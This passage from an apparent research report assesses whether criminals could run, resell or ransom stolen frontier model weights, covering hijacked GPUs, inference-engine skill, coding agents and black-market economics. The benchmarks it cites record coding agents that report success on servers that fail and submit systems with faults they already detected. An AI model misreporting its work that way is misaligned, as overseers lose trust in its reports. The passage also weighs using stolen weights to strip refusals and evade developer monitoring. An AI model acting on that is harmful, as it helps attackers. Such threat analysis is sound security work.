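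A Ray cluster with data-centre GPUs is close to what a thief with stolen weights would need, because its owner has already connected the machines and installed AI software. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Mining pays straight away and needs no customers, and a miner loses little when one machine drops out. The attackers had no stolen frontier model, so the campaign is weak evidence about what they would have done with one.

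Criminals may be turning from cryptocurrency mining to other uses of hijacked computers. Help Net Security reports that Google expects them to prefer LLMjacking because they can resell the access quickly. Cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers for mining, still grew by 20% in 2025, according to Kaspersky. The same attackers can evidently do both. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over exposed models, steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

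Very few hijacked servers would be useful to a group that needs eight linked GPUs to run a frontier-scale model. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), attackers installed the cryptocurrency-mining program XMRig on vulnerable cloud machines within about 48 hours of a software flaw being announced. XMRig runs well on ordinary processors, so its operators can use almost any server they break into. In the cloud break-ins that Google's investigators handled in the second half of 2025, attackers went after data in 73% of cases. In 5%, they hijacked infrastructure to support further attacks, such as phishing, that need no GPUs.

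An owner might notice a hijacked GPU node less quickly than stolen access to a hosted model. At Amazon's price, eight H200s add about $1,000 a day to the bill, while some LLMjacking victims have lost more than $100,000 in a day. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Financial Times that companies which have just adopted AI may think a sudden jump in computing is normal, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售 AI 模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版 3%*. Ticong makes a similar point about universities and medical research centres, which already use a great deal of computing. An attacker who automates heavy use is easier to spot. Crystal Morin of Sysdig gives the example of 2 billion tokens a day in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

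Cost is only one sign. If a company doesn't normally use GPUs, a request for a GPU quota is an obvious warning, and Lojo advises firms that manage clouds for others to review such requests. Ticong recommends matching every new GPU machine to an approved project and user. A company that runs its own GPU cluster may notice its staff's work slowing down.

Hijacked machines are better suited to short jobs than to running a subscription service. Trend Micro's *Inside the Bulletproof Hosting Business* notes that they are the cheapest hosting option but don't last long. If the owner cuts off access, someone running a 7-billion-parameter model can move to almost any computer with a gaming card, but someone running a trillion-parameter model has to find another GPU node and copy at least 600 GB to it. They may also leave a copy of the weights on the old machine for the victim's investigators to find.

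### Hardware that criminals own

Scam conglomerates are the criminal groups most able to buy their own machines, and some already run large computing sites. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with running compounds where captive workers carried out investment scams. They allege that the group laundered the proceeds partly through bitcoin mining. One of its mining businesses, LuBian, was for a time the sixth largest in the world. Prosecutors also moved to confiscate 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion. A group with that much money could easily afford 40 GPUs.

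Prince Group's alleged bitcoin-mining businesses show that a criminal organisation can fill warehouses with specialised machines and supply the electricity, cooling and staff to run them. But bitcoin miners can't run a language model, because their chips only do SHA-256, a fixed calculation on short pieces of data. They can't do the multiplications a model needs, and the machines have no large, fast memory for its weights.

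People mine some other cryptocurrencies on GPUs. Many miners ran racks of gaming cards before Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022, and some criminals may still have them. About 86 cards with 8 GB of memory each could hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, if each card used 7 GB for the weights. They would be a poor substitute for a GPU node, because miners usually connect each card to its computer through a narrow link. Mining moves very little data, but cards sharing a model would exchange results slowly over such links. The owner of such a rack would do better to run a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each card, which would be enough for a large criminal chatbot business.

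A bitcoin mining site would be more useful than the machines in it. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as three modern mining machines. A site with power for 1,000 of those machines could in principle supply more than 300 servers, although the servers need better cooling and much faster networks. Some legitimate mining companies have converted sites into AI data centres, but they had to rebuild much of the interior and hire experienced staff.

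The conglomerate would still need to buy the GPUs, and sellers of servers at this price usually know their customers, but smugglers have obtained them anyway. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced a case against a network that they say used false paperwork to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and elsewhere. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 GPUs. The case shows that a determined buyer with enough money could get 40 GPUs through front companies. It isn't evidence that criminal gangs are buying nodes, since the buyers presumably wanted the hardware for ordinary AI work.

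A group that owns its GPUs can't be cut off by a cloud company, but police can raid its buildings, so it depends on local officials leaving it alone. Chen had advised Cambodia's government and lived openly in the country for years, but in January 2026 the Cambodian authorities arrested him and sent him to China.

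## The skill needed to serve a model across many GPUs

A group with 8 or 40 suitable GPUs still has to make them run one model together. Free software now handles most of this for open-weight models, and a competent engineer can get a basic setup running by following published instructions. No such instructions exist for a closed model, so a thief would have to work out much of what the developer's engineers know.

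### What an inference engine does

An inference engine loads the weights, spreads them over the GPUs and decides which requests the GPUs work on at each moment. Two widely used engines, vLLM and SGLang, are free to download. Both can split a model by its layers or within them. They also support expert parallelism, which puts a mixture-of-experts model's experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Each GPU then stores fewer weights and has more memory left for conversations.

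Serving the model efficiently is difficult because some experts get far more work than others. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a small group of experts handles much of the load in DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At every layer, the other GPUs have to wait for the busiest one. DeepSeek's solution is a program that makes extra copies of the popular experts, for example 32 on top of the usual 256, and arranges them so that the GPUs finish at about the same time. In the SGLang team's tests, this made the system 1.49 times as fast at reading prompts and 2.54 times as fast at writing answers. The program relies on records of earlier requests, so it works less well when users start asking for something different. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB*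 (2026) shows that engineers were still looking for better methods that year.

The engine also has to fit every conversation's KV cache into the memory the weights leave free. It admits new requests as old ones finish, and if it admits too many, the GPU runs out of memory and the program crashes. The SGLang team's GPUs could each process 8,192 tokens at once, but ran out of memory at 16,384 until the team changed the software to handle each batch in two halves.

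Reading prompts and writing answers also interfere with each other when they share GPUs. If one customer submits a long document, everyone else's answers pause while the GPUs read it. Large operators therefore use separate GPUs for the two jobs and copy each conversation's KV cache from the first set to the second. This requires a fast network and a good estimate of how many GPUs each job needs. Red Hat (2025), a software company that works on vLLM, says that combining this separation with expert parallelism causes a "combinatorial explosion" of possible setups, and an operator who chooses a poor one gets a system that works but is slow.

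### Faults and repairs

Beginners mostly struggle to get a model to start. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 705 failures that people running DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. About 61% were crashes. The paper traced 46% of the failures to the software environment, such as incompatible versions of two programs, and 25% to users' settings. A patient person can solve many of these problems by searching for the error message. Only 29 of the crashes involved faults with devices or clusters, probably because most users of these models had one GPU or a few.

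Faults that produce no error message are harder to deal with. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 28 root causes among 929 bugs from five engines. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), which cites that study, more than 35% of the bugs made the engine freeze or give wrong answers instead of crashing. A criminal crew could spend days sorting stolen documents before noticing that the results were nonsense.

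Even expert operators often have trouble serving models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents that occurred on Microsoft's model-serving platform between April and June 2025, or more than one a day. About 60% started in the inference engine and 20% in the infrastructure, such as a faulty machine. Microsoft's monitoring caught about 74% automatically, and engineers had to issue an urgent software fix for about 28%.

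Microsoft runs many models for many customers, so a gang with one model would have far fewer incidents. But Microsoft often recovered by sending requests to other machines, moving work off a bad node or adding capacity. A gang with a single node could do none of these and would have to wait until somebody found the fault. The delay would matter little to a ransomware crew working through files overnight, but a chatbot seller might lose customers.

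### How far a basic setup falls short

DeepSeek disclosed that its service used an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, over 24 hours in February 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. At $2 per GPU per hour, that would cost about $87,100 a day. DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists the software behind the service, much of which the company released the same week.

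About two months later, the SGLang team published a reproduction on 96 H100s using DeepSeek's released software. They compared it with a basic setup in which each copy of the model ran on 16 GPUs, with every layer split across them. The table shows the speed per node of eight GPUs. The figures for the basic setup are calculated from the speed-ups the team reported.

| Setup | GPUs | Input tokens a second | Output tokens a second |
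|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | About 1,800 H800s on average | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| SGLang, expert setup | 96 H100s | 52,300 | 22,300 |
| SGLang, basic setup | 16 H100s per copy | About 16,000 | About 4,300 |

These numbers don't show that SGLang's version generates text faster than DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek measured a live service, while the SGLang team tested reading and writing separately, each as if the other had unlimited hardware. DeepSeek's input figure also counts text its servers had already processed for earlier requests. Without that text, the figure is about 32,000.

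The basic setup wrote answers about a fifth as fast as the expert one. That is a serious handicap for a company that competes on price but a small one for a criminal group. Sixteen GPUs in the basic setup would produce about 8,600 tokens a second, enough to give 200 customers ten tokens a second each and leave plenty of capacity for reading their prompts. The test of Kimi K3 on 16 H200s produced only 147 tokens a second, partly because Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters and the tester sent far fewer requests at once. The slow conversion of the model's 4-bit weights probably contributed too. The choice of model and software can therefore change the number of GPUs needed by a factor of ten or more.

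The most difficult techniques also help only when a model has many users. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), an analysis by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that a provider needs several nodes to run large mixture-of-experts models efficiently, and enough customers to keep them busy. One of DeepSeek's methods lets GPUs calculate on half of a batch while they exchange data for the other half. In the SGLang team's tests, it made text generation 25.5% faster when each GPU handled 256 requests at once, but 27% slower when each handled 32. A gang with a few dozen users could therefore skip such methods without losing speed.

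### Published recipes and newer models

SGLang's *Multi-Node Deployment* page links to instructions for running several very large models, including the 96-GPU DeepSeek setup. Another of these guides, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), covers running a model of about a trillion parameters on 128 H200s. It describes the same two problems, slow communication between nodes and uneven workloads among the experts, and gives solutions. Later guides cover newer hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model generated 4.8 times as many tokens per GPU on Nvidia's GB200, a system that links 72 GPUs at high speed, as on the H100.

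By 2026, support for a new open-weight model could arrive on the day of its release. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, starting on its release day. The vLLM and SGLang engines could both run it immediately on Nvidia GPUs, and most of the published recipes worked without major problems. Engineers kept improving them. On the B300, SGLang became three times as fast in less than a week, and on the GB300 much of the gain came from changing how many GPUs processed prompts and how many generated answers. Shan and colleagues estimate that the work took thousands of engineering hours. Most of it went into the free versions of the two engines, so later users get the benefit by installing an update.

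Technical difficulty is unlikely to keep criminals away from large models. A tool seller or ransomware crew with one recent GPU node and one good system administrator could probably run a published trillion-parameter model, at least for a few users. The evidence that ordinary users can do this is thin and comes mainly from one user who tested Kimi K3 on H200s.

### What a thief of closed weights would lack

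An engine needs code that describes every step of the model's calculation. Stolen weights would probably come without that code, because a file of weights contains only the numbers used in the calculation. RAND suggests that an attacker might infer a conventional design from the weights, but developers change their designs between versions. DeepSeek V4 replaced its predecessor's attention method with two new ones, which made the KV cache about 50 times smaller for conversations of a million tokens. vLLM's developers had to write new memory management for it, even though DeepSeek had explained the design in a technical report.

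A small mistake in the configuration can also ruin the output. Nvidia's engine, TensorRT-LLM, contained code that assumed each token's intermediate result was 4,096 numbers long. This was true of the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, but V4 Pro uses 7,168. A safety check stopped the engine from running V4 Pro, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of correcting the code. The engine then ran without reporting an error and produced invalid text for over a week, until Shan and colleagues found and fixed the fault. They knew the correct length and could see that two other engines ran the model properly, but a thief might have neither advantage.

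The tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens that the model reads, matters for a similar reason. If the numbering is wrong, the model receives different words from those the user typed, and its answers make no sense. Yu and colleagues found that tokenizer faults typically caused wrong output, which makes them harder to trace than a crash.

The best evidence about speed comes from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Engines get most of their speed from kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a particular kind of chip. On the day DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, AMD's MI355X lacked suitable kernels for several of the model's operations and had to use slow general-purpose code. Each user got one or two tokens a second, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning would have taken about an hour. AMD's engineers then wrote the missing kernels, and total output rose more than a hundredfold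 in 26 days. Someone without a closed model's kernels might get correct answers too slowly for anything except overnight work.

The developer may also have written its kernels for chips the thief doesn't have. Google runs Gemini on processors of its own design, and Anthropic uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Weights aren't tied to one type of chip, but software written for Google's processors won't run on an Nvidia GPU. Even two Nvidia chips can need different setups. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H800's computing speed at 16-bit precision. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a setup designed for the H20 that reached 5,700 output tokens a second per node with DeepSeek-R1.

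AMD's 26 days are only a rough guide to how long a thief would take. AMD had the model's published code and description, a professional team, and strong reasons to hurry. A thief would have less information and probably fewer people, so would probably take longer. But AMD was trying to match Nvidia's speed for large numbers of users, and its version technically worked on the first day. A thief who wants to summarise stolen files could stop much earlier. The immediate support from vLLM and SGLang is even weaker evidence, because their developers had almost certainly worked on the model before its release.

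The difficulty also depends heavily on what the thief took. Someone who copied the developer's serving code along with the weights would avoid most of the guesswork, though the code might rely on other internal software that the thief didn't take. An insider is more likely than an outside hacker to know which files belong together. Nobody outside the companies knows how unusual their models' designs are, so a good team could need days to months to get a stolen closed model working, and some thieves would never manage it.

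### What criminals have shown they can do

Criminal operators have shown technical skill, but mostly in work that does not require splitting one calculation across many GPUs, such as running a gateway, a set of small models like Nytheon's, or a hijacked mining cluster like ShadowRay's.

Some forum users do discuss running larger models. Cyberoo, an Italian security company, describes a 2026 thread on an underground forum where members compared hosted models with ones on their own or rented machines. They praised a version of GLM-5, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, that no longer refuses requests. They also admitted that such a model needs a lot of memory and GPU power, that inference is expensive or complex, and that running it takes more maintenance than an account with a commercial provider. Some complained that uncensored models invented functions and software libraries.

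The thread shows that some criminals understand the trade-offs, but not that any of them split a model across several GPUs. It is also only one discussion, which Cyberoo chose because it was interesting. Several members had also studied the resold Claude access on offer. They noticed, for example, that supposedly different models reasoned in identical ways, and suspected that the seller had substituted a cheaper one. Noticing this takes a good understanding of how models behave, but much less knowledge of the hardware that runs them.

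Other evidence suggests that ordinary forum members have limited skill. The Cambridge study found few signs of novices learning to build working programs with AI. *From Hackers to Founders* (2026), a report on three forums by the security company Radware, describes professional-looking criminal websites whose creators had AI write the code and did not understand how it worked. This can succeed for a site that sells phone numbers, since the owner can see at once whether it works, but it is much harder to check whether a model is quietly giving wrong answers. Radware studied open forums with many young members, so its report is weak evidence about ransomware groups.

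### Hiring a specialist

Criminal groups have long recruited people with technical skills, sometimes without telling them who they were working for. In 2018 US prosecutors said that FIN7, a gang that stole payment card data, had used a fake security company called Combi Security to recruit hackers. Chat logs leaked in 2022 from Conti, a ransomware group, showed that it paid salaries, had managers and looked for staff on ordinary job sites. A group organised like Conti could hire a systems engineer in the same way. The engineer might not realise the weights were stolen, especially if the employer claimed to have trained the model itself.

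The job adverts that researchers have published are for other work, such as training a model further on malware code or building automated call centres, neither of which involves running a very large model. This is weak evidence that criminals couldn't find an engineer with that skill, because nobody is likely to advertise for one before having a model to run, and a careful group would recruit privately.

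Legitimate companies compete with criminal groups for these engineers. The teams behind vLLM and SGLang have each started a company and raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Shan and colleagues. An engineer who can write fast kernels for a new model can earn a great deal legally. But a gang with an open-weight model needs only a capable administrator who can follow instructions, and such people are much more common. Top specialists matter mainly for closed models, where someone has to supply the missing software, and for selling access on a large scale.

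An engineer who gets the model running could copy the weights, as an outside host could. Ransomware groups handle a similar problem by giving affiliates access to a control panel while the core team keeps the source code. But the person who repairs a model's servers can usually reach its files, so the group has to trust that person or watch them closely.

### Coding agents as a substitute

Coding agents, AI models that write and test software on their own, might replace some of this expertise. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to build a complete serving system. Each agent had eight hours, without internet access, to improve a simple working server. The benchmark then replayed recorded coding sessions and measured the value of the answers that arrived on time per dollar of GPU cost. It compared the results with vLLM and SGLang, and rejected any system that gave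 wrong answers or skipped part of the work.

| Models used as agents | Attempts | Working systems | Better than both standard engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT 6 Astra | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT 6.1 Sol, GPT 6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12 | 3 | 0 |

One of the best agents, Sonnet 5.5, built a system that delivered 4.87 times as much value per dollar as vLLM when serving Gemma E4B, a small Google model. The four open-weight models in the last row, which a criminal could in principle run privately, produced only three working systems in 12 attempts. A criminal who wanted an agent's help would therefore do best with Claude or GPT, whose developers can see the requests. But criminals already have plenty of stolen access to these models, and a request to speed up a server looks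 like ordinary engineering. A company that knew its weights had been stolen could still look for customers describing its model's design.

A thief's problem is closer to getting a serving engine to run a model it doesn't yet support than to building a faster server, though speed is easier to measure. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 53 real changes to the serving engine SGLang, 12 of which involved support for new models or hardware. The best two agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 75% of the tasks. For 19 of the tasks, the tests included running the whole server, and about a third of the solutions that had passed every other test failed this one. In one task, which involved a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, 16 of 33 solutions passed all the smaller tests but failed to serve the model correctly.

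A novice would have trouble catching this kind of mistake, because the agent reports success and the program starts normally. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents often checked their work with short requests, and so missed stalls on long prompts and crashes that occurred only when several requests ran at once. Some agents submitted systems with faults they had already detected. An experienced engineer would know to test for these problems, so agents may help experienced people more than beginners.

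Agents also need supervision on long jobs. *EngineAgent* (2026), a study of agents that add models to the engines used on phones and other small devices, notes that coding agents often stop early unless a person tells them to continue, so the researchers had to add a program that restarted them. An agent also isn't always the best tool. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, nine of the 22 working systems delivered less value than the better of two standard engines that anyone can download.

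The largest gap in the evidence on agents is that they have been tested on little hardware. ServerBench used one or two GPUs and models of up to 27 billion parameters, and SWE-Serve used at most one GPU. An agent working on a trillion-parameter model would also have to deal with uneven load across experts, slow links and machine failures, and each experiment would occupy one or more full nodes. At $5.20 per GPU per hour, eight hours of trial and error on 40 GPUs would cost about $1,660, a small sum for a ransomware group but a large one for a forum novice.

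## Whether thieves would run, sell or ransom stolen weights

A group that has stolen a model can run it or try to profit from the files another way. Running it costs money every month, so it makes sense only if the model is much better than those the group can already download for free or use through stolen accounts.

### What a stolen frontier model would add

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take a leading open-weight model, find the closed model that scores about the same, and count the time between the two releases.

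*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the most detailed estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. In one test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as attacking a website or finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. The other test used simulated company networks without active defenders. On one of them, a full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed.

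Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag on hacking tests at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. On its index of general ability, the lag has averaged four months since January, a gap that Epoch AI compares to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Positive Technologies and ITMO give a wider range of 5 to 13 months. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that they think it becomes noticeably easier for attackers to get started even with this delay.

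Even a short lag in months can mean a large difference in ability if the closed models have just improved quickly. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of its largest jumps yet, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning the flaws into working attacks.

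A stolen model's advantage over open models also shrinks while the thieves prepare to use it. Suppose open models are six months behind, and a group steals a model two months after its release and needs another two months to get it running. The group then has two months before an open model is as good. It would have longer if it stole the model before release, or if open developers took more than six months to catch up.

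A free model may be good enough for criminal groups. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a free model, took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

Open models already let criminals avoid monitoring and bans. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and saw mentions of open models such as GLM and DeepSeek rise sharply. Bitsight found skilled members moving to these models because nobody logs requests or closes accounts on a rented server. A stolen account gives a criminal a stronger model, but the developer can monitor its use. Only stolen weights would give criminals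 the strongest models without that monitoring.

Stolen weights would also give thieves access to abilities that a developer restricts, because they would avoid the developer's filters and could often remove the model's trained refusals. This could matter for Anthropic's Mythos, whose safeguards greatly reduce its help with harmful hacking. A stolen copy might give an intruder help that no account would provide, but a fraudster who wants polite, convincing messages would gain almost nothing.

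### Five ways to use the weights

The table compares what a thief could do with stolen weights. The rental cost is based on running a trillion-parameter model on eight H200s at $3 an hour each.

| Choice | Gain | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private use | Strong, unmonitored help with the group's own crimes | $17,520 a month, or less for occasional use, plus an engineer | The engineer or host copies the weights |
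| Paid access | Monthly subscriptions | Rent all month, spare capacity, customer support | Cheaper rivals; the developer subscribes and recognises its model |
| Selling copies | A single payment | A storage drive and a way to prove the files are real | The buyer cheats, resells the files or works for the police |
| Extorting the developer | Possibly millions of dollars | Very little | The developer refuses and helps police find the thief |
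| Passing them to a state | Money or protection | A trusted contact | Non-payment, and long sentences for espionage |

A thief needs much less equipment to sell or ransom weights than to run them. Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Even the assumed 5-trillion-parameter model would fit on one large hard disk at that precision. A group with no GPUs and no engineers could therefore make money from a frontier-scale model if it found someone willing to pay.

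A group could combine several of these choices by using the model privately for months, then selling it, and finally threatening to publish it. The reverse order would hardly work, because an extortion demand alerts the developer and a published model has no buyers. Private use also gives the group time to find out how good the model is before it sets a price.

### What private use would have to earn

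A ransomware crew that uses the model for its own attacks needs no customers. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers on behalf of victims, put the median ransom payment at $140,000 in the third quarter of 2025. One extra payment of that size would rent eight H200s for eight months. A core team that kept 20% of the payment, as LockBit's did, would get $28,000, enough for about seven weeks.

To justify running stolen weights, a crew would need a payment it could not have received by using an open model or a stolen account, and this is hard to show in advance. Open models are also cheap to use when somebody else hosts them. At listed prices, AISI estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Renting eight H200s for a day at $3 an hour each costs $576, enough for about 480 of the DeepSeek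 runs. DeepSeek's model got less far in the test, but a crew can afford many failed attempts at that price.

Better hacking may also add little to a crew's income. Coveware found that only about 23% of victims paid in the same quarter, and a crew that breaks into twice as many companies still has to persuade them to pay and then launder the money. A stronger model would be worth most to a crew that can already do both but can't get into well-defended companies that could afford large ransoms.

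### How many subscribers would cover the rent

To break even, a seller of access needs as many customers as the monthly rent divided by the monthly price. The table uses the rents for 8 and 40 GPUs at $3 per GPU per hour. Jet Night, which resells stolen access, charges about $60. The other prices come from Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE, who told Vedomosti that standard criminal chatbots cost $20 to $50 a month, premium ones $200 to $350, and the most expensive $1,000.

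| Monthly price | Customers to cover 8 GPUs ($17,520) | Customers to cover 40 GPUs ($87,600) |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 876 | 4,380 |
| $60 | 292 | 1,460 |
| $200 | 88 | 438 |
| $1,000 | 18 | 88 |

The WormGPT service whose code leaked had about 200 paying users. With that many customers, the seller would have to charge each of them about $88 a month to cover eight GPUs, or $438 to cover 40. Both prices are within the range Skulkin gives, but most of the customers he describes are beginners, who probably wouldn't pay $438.

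Some services may be larger. Help Net Security mentions a 2026 breach of WormGPT that exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users. If one in twenty of them paid, as in the leaked service, 950 customers paying $60 each would bring in $57,000 a month. That would cover the cost of eight GPUs three times over, but not the cost of 40.

The calculation leaves out the wages of whoever keeps the model running and the money the seller loses to launderers, payment services and refunds. If an engineer costs $8,000 a month and fees take a fifth of each payment, the seller keeps $48 of every $60 and needs 532 customers for eight GPUs or 1,992 for 40. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the theft, downtime and any profit.

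It also assumes that the GPUs can serve every paying customer. After loading a 600 GB model, eight H200s have about 528 GB left for conversations. If the stolen model used as much memory per token as Mistral Large 3, a programming job with 100,000 tokens would take about 35 GB, so only 15 customers could run such jobs at once. Short questions take far less, and few subscribers are active at the same moment, so the seller's costs depend heavily on how customers use the model.

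Competitors with stolen access can charge less than a seller who pays for GPUs. According to Help Net Security, one reseller listed a GLM model at $0.053 per million input tokens, when the official price was $1.12. Processing input with DeepSeek's model on rented GPUs would cost much more than the reseller charged. In the SGLang team's tests, eight H100s in a basic setup processed about 16,000 input tokens a second. At $24 an hour for the node, that is about $0.42 per million tokens, even with the GPUs always busy. The expert setup would lower it to about $0.13. The reseller may have been using stolen credentials or passing off a cheaper model as GLM, but its customers see the price and not how the reseller achieves it.

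A seller of stolen weights could escape this competition by offering something a stolen account can't, such as hacking help that the developer blocks. A few dozen professional hackers paying $1,000 a month each would cover the rent for eight GPUs. But the service would attract the developer's investigators, who could subscribe and compare its answers with those of their own model. They would then know that somebody had stolen the weights, even if they didn't know where the machines were.

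### Why copies are hard to sell

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Legitimate companies deal with this through patents and confidentiality agreements, but a thief can't use either because no court would enforce them.

A seller can partly get around this problem by letting the buyer question the model without receiving the files. However, this shows only that the seller has access to a good model, and a thief with a stolen Claude API key could give the same demonstration. The seller could instead hand over a small part of the files, but because the model is closed, the buyer would have nothing to compare the numbers with. A full test requires a GPU node, an engineer who can get the model running, and the complete weights, so the buyer would have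 everything being sold before the test could begin.

The buyer also can't be sure of being the only one. The thief can copy the weights easily, so even a seller who promises exclusivity has a strong incentive to sell them again. Each new copy makes the model less useful to buyers who already have it, especially those who want to sell access, and makes it more likely that somebody will publish it for free. A careful buyer would therefore offer much less than the model would be worth to a sole owner.

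Fraud lowers the price further. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio argue that cheats, known to criminals as rippers, in effect tax every trade in open markets for stolen credentials, because buyers offer less to allow for the times they will receive nothing. People with valuable goods then do better by using them or trading with people they already trust. The goods left in the open market are mostly fakes or things that their owners found hard to turn into money.

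By this argument, an offer of frontier weights on an open forum would be suspicious, particularly a cheap one. But criminal markets do sell many genuine stolen logins, helped by seller ratings and by escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer is satisfied. Logins suit this trade because a buyer can test one in seconds and replace it for a few dollars. Weights are expensive and slow to test, and a thief has at most a few models to sell, so neither side has much chance to build a reputation.

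### What sellers of stolen secrets have received

In August 2016, the Shadow Brokers tried an open auction of hacking tools that security researchers traced to the US National Security Agency. The group first published some of the tools as proof, and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they exploited real flaws in its products. The group then invited bids in bitcoin for the rest, setting no closing date and saying that losing bidders would not get their money back. By October it had received about two bitcoin, or little more than $1,000.

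Buyers could see that the tools were genuine, so the auction probably failed because they didn't trust the seller. In April 2017 the group released many of the remaining tools for free, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world. The tools were clearly worth far more than two bitcoin to somebody. The case has one large weakness as a test of the market, since many researchers suspected that the group worked for Russian intelligence and cared more about embarrassing the Americans than about money.

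Peter Williams made much more money by selling privately. He was a senior manager at Trenchant, a division of the US defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for governments. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. US prosecutors said that over three years he had sold at least eight components of these tools to a Russian broker whose customers included the Russian government. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, although the broker had promised him more. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

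Williams avoided most of the problems that ruined the auction. He sold repeatedly to a specialist who could test the goods, under written contracts, some of which included payment for continued support. A thief with frontier weights might want a similar arrangement, because a buyer would need help with the missing code. Even so, Williams received less than 4% of the $35 million that prosecutors said the thefts cost his employer.

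In May 2026 TeamPCP, a group that attacks software developers by hiding malware in packages they install, offered to sell internal files from Mistral AI for $25,000. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the price was negotiable and the group would sell to only one buyer, which could be Mistral itself. The group threatened to publish the files for free if nobody bought them within a week. CNews reports that the group offered to delete the files if Mistral paid.

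The forum post contained no samples or other technical proof. TeamPCP instead told buyers to judge it by its earlier attacks, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*. Mistral confirmed a break-in. Its spokesperson said the attackers had shared an extract containing code for managing customers and billing, according to Clubic's *Des hackers affirment détenir 450 dépôts privés de Mistral AI*. The company said they had reached only non-critical files.

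TeamPCP could not have been selling a frontier-scale model, because the collection held about 450 code repositories and 5 GB of data, while Mistral Large 4 takes up 525 GB even at 4 bits per weight. But some of the archive names refer to internal code for running and retraining models. A thief who already had the weights of a closed Mistral model would want that kind of code, so the stolen code and weights could be worth more together than separately. CNews reports that the same wave of attacks also reached two OpenAI employees' systems and exposed credentials from a limited number of OpenAI's code repositories.

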